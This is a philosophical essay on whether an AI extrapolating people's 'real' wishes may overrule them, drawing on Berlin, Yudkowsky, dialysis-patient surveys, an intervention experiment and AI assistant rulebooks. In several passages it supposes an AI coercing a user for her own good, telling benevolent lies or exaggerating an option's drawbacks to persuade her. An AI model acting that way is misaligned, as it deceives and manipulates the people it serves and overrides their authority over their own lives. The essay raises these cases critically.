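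Berlin rejected the claim that forcing someone isn't coercion if their real self has willed it. He did not deny that coercion can benefit the person coerced. Locking Ruth out of her job interview might conceivably do her good, but it would still be against her will. Describing it as giving her what she really wants makes it seem to need no justification.

The word "volition" makes that mistake easy. Fred wants box B in a fairly ordinary sense, since he would ask for it as soon as he learned where the diamond was. If we also say that Ruth "wants" to turn down the job, we treat a disputed forecast as if it were a request.

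A defender of extrapolation could reply that Berlin's rulers took their idea of the real self from a doctrine, whereas an extrapolator works from the person's own beliefs and values. This difference is important, but *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person's preferences don't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Anyone who corrects preferences has to take those standards from elsewhere, and a ruler could choose them to suit a doctrine.

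### The limits on helping a friend

Yudkowsky's rule for everyday life is that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky notes that society recognises dangerous exceptions, such as between parents and children.

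Yudkowsky bases the rule on two human weaknesses. People are too unreliable at extrapolating each other, and they have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Because these weaknesses are human, he thinks a genie, or a very capable AI, needs different precautions. The fatal-wish example shows that he doesn't want such a machine simply to obey.

This makes the protection conditional. If an extrapolator was accurate and was not inclined to run Ruth's life, neither reason would prevent it from overruling her. Somebody would first have to establish that it had those qualities, and its designers would be poor judges because they have the same weaknesses as everyone else. Berlin's objection applies even to an infallible extrapolator, which would still be coercing Ruth if it locked her out of the interview.

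### Forbidding and commanding

For distant volitions, Yudkowsky gives warnings more weight than recommendations, so an extrapolator could advise Fred not to burn some unread letters without advising him to study them. He wants the system to "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He reasons that preventing something usually rules out only a small share of possible futures, while bringing about something specific steers people into a small share. He wrote the rule for humanity as a whole, but the same reasoning can apply to one person.

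Suppose Nadia has decided to leave her husband. The extrapolator predicts that a very distant version of her would regret leaving, for reasons Nadia can't understand now. If it forbids her to leave, it forces her to keep living with a man she wants to be away from.

A rough calculation shows the difference from the letters. Let p be the probability that the extrapolation is right, H the harm that a ban prevents if it is right, and C what the ban costs the present person whether or not it is right. A ban does more good than harm only if

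p × H > C.

If burning the letters might do a harm of 10 and keeping them does a harm of 0.1, a ban is worthwhile whenever p is above 1 per cent. If leaving might do Nadia a harm of 40 and staying against her will does her a harm of 30, p has to be above 75 per cent. A very distant extrapolation rarely deserves that much confidence, and someone who thinks coercion is wrong in itself would want an even higher threshold. A command to do something can also pass easily if the burden is small, and moving the letters somewhere dry would burden Fred about as little as not burning them.

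So the asymmetry is a good rule of thumb when prohibitions restrict a person little and commands restrict them a lot. Yudkowsky's distinction between narrow and wide slices of the future covers Nadia's case if we apply it to what the ban leaves open. Fred can do almost anything except burn the letters, but Nadia has to stay married, so her prohibition is in effect a command.

Irreversible decisions are harder. Suppose a man on dialysis decides to stop, knowing that he will probably die within weeks. If his extrapolated self would have wanted to continue, the loss is enormous and he can't undo it. But forbidding him to stop means attaching him to a machine against his will, typically three times a week, for the rest of his life. The extrapolator could reasonably ask him to wait two weeks, have a doctor check whether he is depressed or in treatable pain, and introduce him to patients who considered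 stopping and carried on. These steps would let him consider the warning properly without burdening him much, and if he still wanted to stop, he would be disagreeing with an argument he had heard.

### How much leeway patients allow

Another approach is to ask people in advance how much authority others should have to overrule them. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 dialysis patients about advance directives, which are instructions for a person's treatment in case they can no longer decide. The patients said whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and their surrogate (the person deciding on their behalf) should have to override that choice if doing so was in their best interests.

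| Leeway to override the instruction | Patients (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| A little | 19 |
| A lot | 11 |
| Complete | 31 |

Seven in ten patients chose one of the two extremes, so any single rule would go strongly against the wishes of a large group. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) found more support for discretion in *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*. They asked patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide, doctors should follow their stated preferences about resuscitation or whether their family and physician should decide. Among seriously ill adults, 78 per cent preferred to leave the decision to family and physician, as did 71 per cent of hospital patients aged 80 or over.

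These patients were giving authority to people, often relatives, and not to a machine's forecast of what they would want with better information. They were also imagining a time when they could no longer decide, whereas Ruth can argue back. But their answers varied, which is a good reason to ask Ruth how much leeway she would give an extrapolator. She might let it overrule her about her pension but not about her family.

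### What people do with someone else's informed preference

Leeway helps the person who grants it only if others use it as that person would want. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 students decided for other people who faced a choice between a sure payment and a lottery. The lottery paid nothing a fifth of the time, but it paid €1 more on average than the sure payment. The students could either impose one of the options or let the other person choose, and their own pay didn't depend on the outcome.

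As a group, the students were more willing to override an uninformed choice than an informed one. Twenty-two per cent intervened when the other person didn't know the lottery's odds, compared with about 8 per cent when the other person did. Of the 600 students, 434 intervened in neither case. In an earlier experiment with 300 students, they also intervened less often the more draws from the lottery the other person could see before choosing.

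Grossmann also gave the students something close to a perfect short extrapolation. The other person didn't know the odds, but the students learned for certain which option that person would have chosen with full information. Mill's view implies that anyone who intervenes should impose that option, whatever they would choose themselves. Grossmann's model allows for a mixture of motives:

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z).

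Here W(z) is how good the intervener considers option z. U(z) is 1 if the intervener prefers z and 0 otherwise, and V(z) is the same for the other person's informed preference. If φ is 0, the intervener cares only about what the other person would want, and if φ is 1, only about their own taste. Grossmann estimated φ at 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Interveners were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the sure payment if they learned that the other person would prefer it, but they still gave substantial weight to their own taste.

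They also leaned towards the safer option. When the intervener and the informed person both preferred the sure payment, 43 out of 54 interveners imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 out of 23 imposed it, so nearly half chose something that neither of them wanted. These groups are small. Grossmann suggests that interveners may have feared responsibility for a bad result, though the experiment couldn't test this. A hospital or company running an extrapolator might prefer whatever is easiest to defend for the same reason.

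Most students preferred informing people to overruling them, and about four in five shared the odds when they could. In a version that also let them intervene, 15 of the 236 who shared the odds imposed an option, compared with 13 of the 54 who withheld them. Grossmann estimates that about 3 per cent of participants withheld information as part of a strategy for intervening. Even a few such people could do a lot of harm if they were in charge of an extrapolator, because they would control what the person knows about the choice.

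The stakes were small, and people couldn't object before a student overruled them, so the experiment doesn't test how interveners respond to rejection. It is still useful evidence for Berlin's worry, because many interveners didn't simply carry out what someone would want with full information, even when they knew exactly what that was.

### Published rules for AI assistants

AI assistants already face a mild version of this problem when someone asks for something that may not serve their goals. *Claude's Constitution*, a new set of principles Anthropic published for its Claude models on 22 January 2026, says Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, their unstated standards, their autonomy and their wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. The user's right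 to decide covers matters "within their own life and purview", which would include Ruth's career but not Fred's plan to kill Steve.

The same text appeals to extrapolation when it discusses dependence on the assistant, accepting reliance on Claude that people "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, unless the user has said they want to improve their own skills. In that case, Claude can judge what the user would endorse from what they have said, and has little to extrapolate.

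Anthropic also says that Claude should not make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to decide how much latitude users should have. It also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions, so the text is evidence of the company's aims rather than of how Claude treats users.

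The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, similarly says the assistant should point out when a request seems to conflict with someone's broader goals, and then respect their decision. Under either document, an assistant could tell Ruth why it thinks she would regret taking the job, but should then help her with her application.

Edelman and colleagues criticise this method of writing values down as text, as in the Model Spec, because such texts give no definite account of what values are or how they are structured. They want models of value that can distinguish a change someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. The phrase "endorse on reflection" describes that distinction but doesn't specify how much reflection to imagine, so the assistant has to decide. A student might endorse, after a minute's reflection,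 having an assistant write every essay, but after a year they might wish they had learned to write.

### Honesty and law as fixed limits

The rules so far weigh the person's present wishes against their deeper interests. *Position*, the June 2026 paper that declines to rely on coherent extrapolated volition, instead proposes limits that neither can override. Under its proposal, an AI should pursue competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, but only within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI guided by extrapolated volition would carry out a benevolent deception if it concluded that idealized people would endorse it, but the paper's proposal would still forbid it.

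*Position* treats honesty as a constraint because lies can produce good results. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may help a patient stick to it, and hiding the good points of a doomed business plan may persuade someone to abandon it. An AI that optimised only for outcomes would learn to do both. The paper lets the AI choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor can, but doesn't let it make things up.

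The limit can work against a person when both her present self and her extrapolated self reject it. Suppose a runner asks her AI coach to tell her she is on course to finish a marathon even if she isn't, because she knows from experience that she gives up otherwise. Her extrapolated self agrees. The coach could encourage her truthfully or agree never to discuss her chances, but it couldn't give her the false assurance she asked for. The limit therefore overrules a competent adult about her own race, but it also means that nobody has to trust a machine's judgement about which lies people would welcome.

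*Position* concedes that absolute honesty and lawfulness are utopian, since users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. It accepts an assistant that writes the pitch but refuses to invent a testimonial, and hopes that standards will rise. But it holds that the system must never assert what it represents as false. If a law requires the system to assert a falsehood, its developers have to obey or leave that market.

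Lawfulness often favours the present person. In many countries, a competent adult has the right to refuse treatment, so an AI bound by the law could not force dialysis on the man who wants to stop, even if it were sure that his wiser self would continue. But the law could work against Nadia if she lived somewhere that made divorce very difficult. *Position* asks for predictable rules that apply to everyone rather than blind obedience to every statute, but this doesn't settle how much an assistant could do to help her leave.

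A rejection also means less if the extrapolator was dishonest. If it exaggerated the drawbacks of running the department to persuade Ruth, she would be responding to a false description, and neither accepting nor rejecting the job would show what she thinks of the real one.
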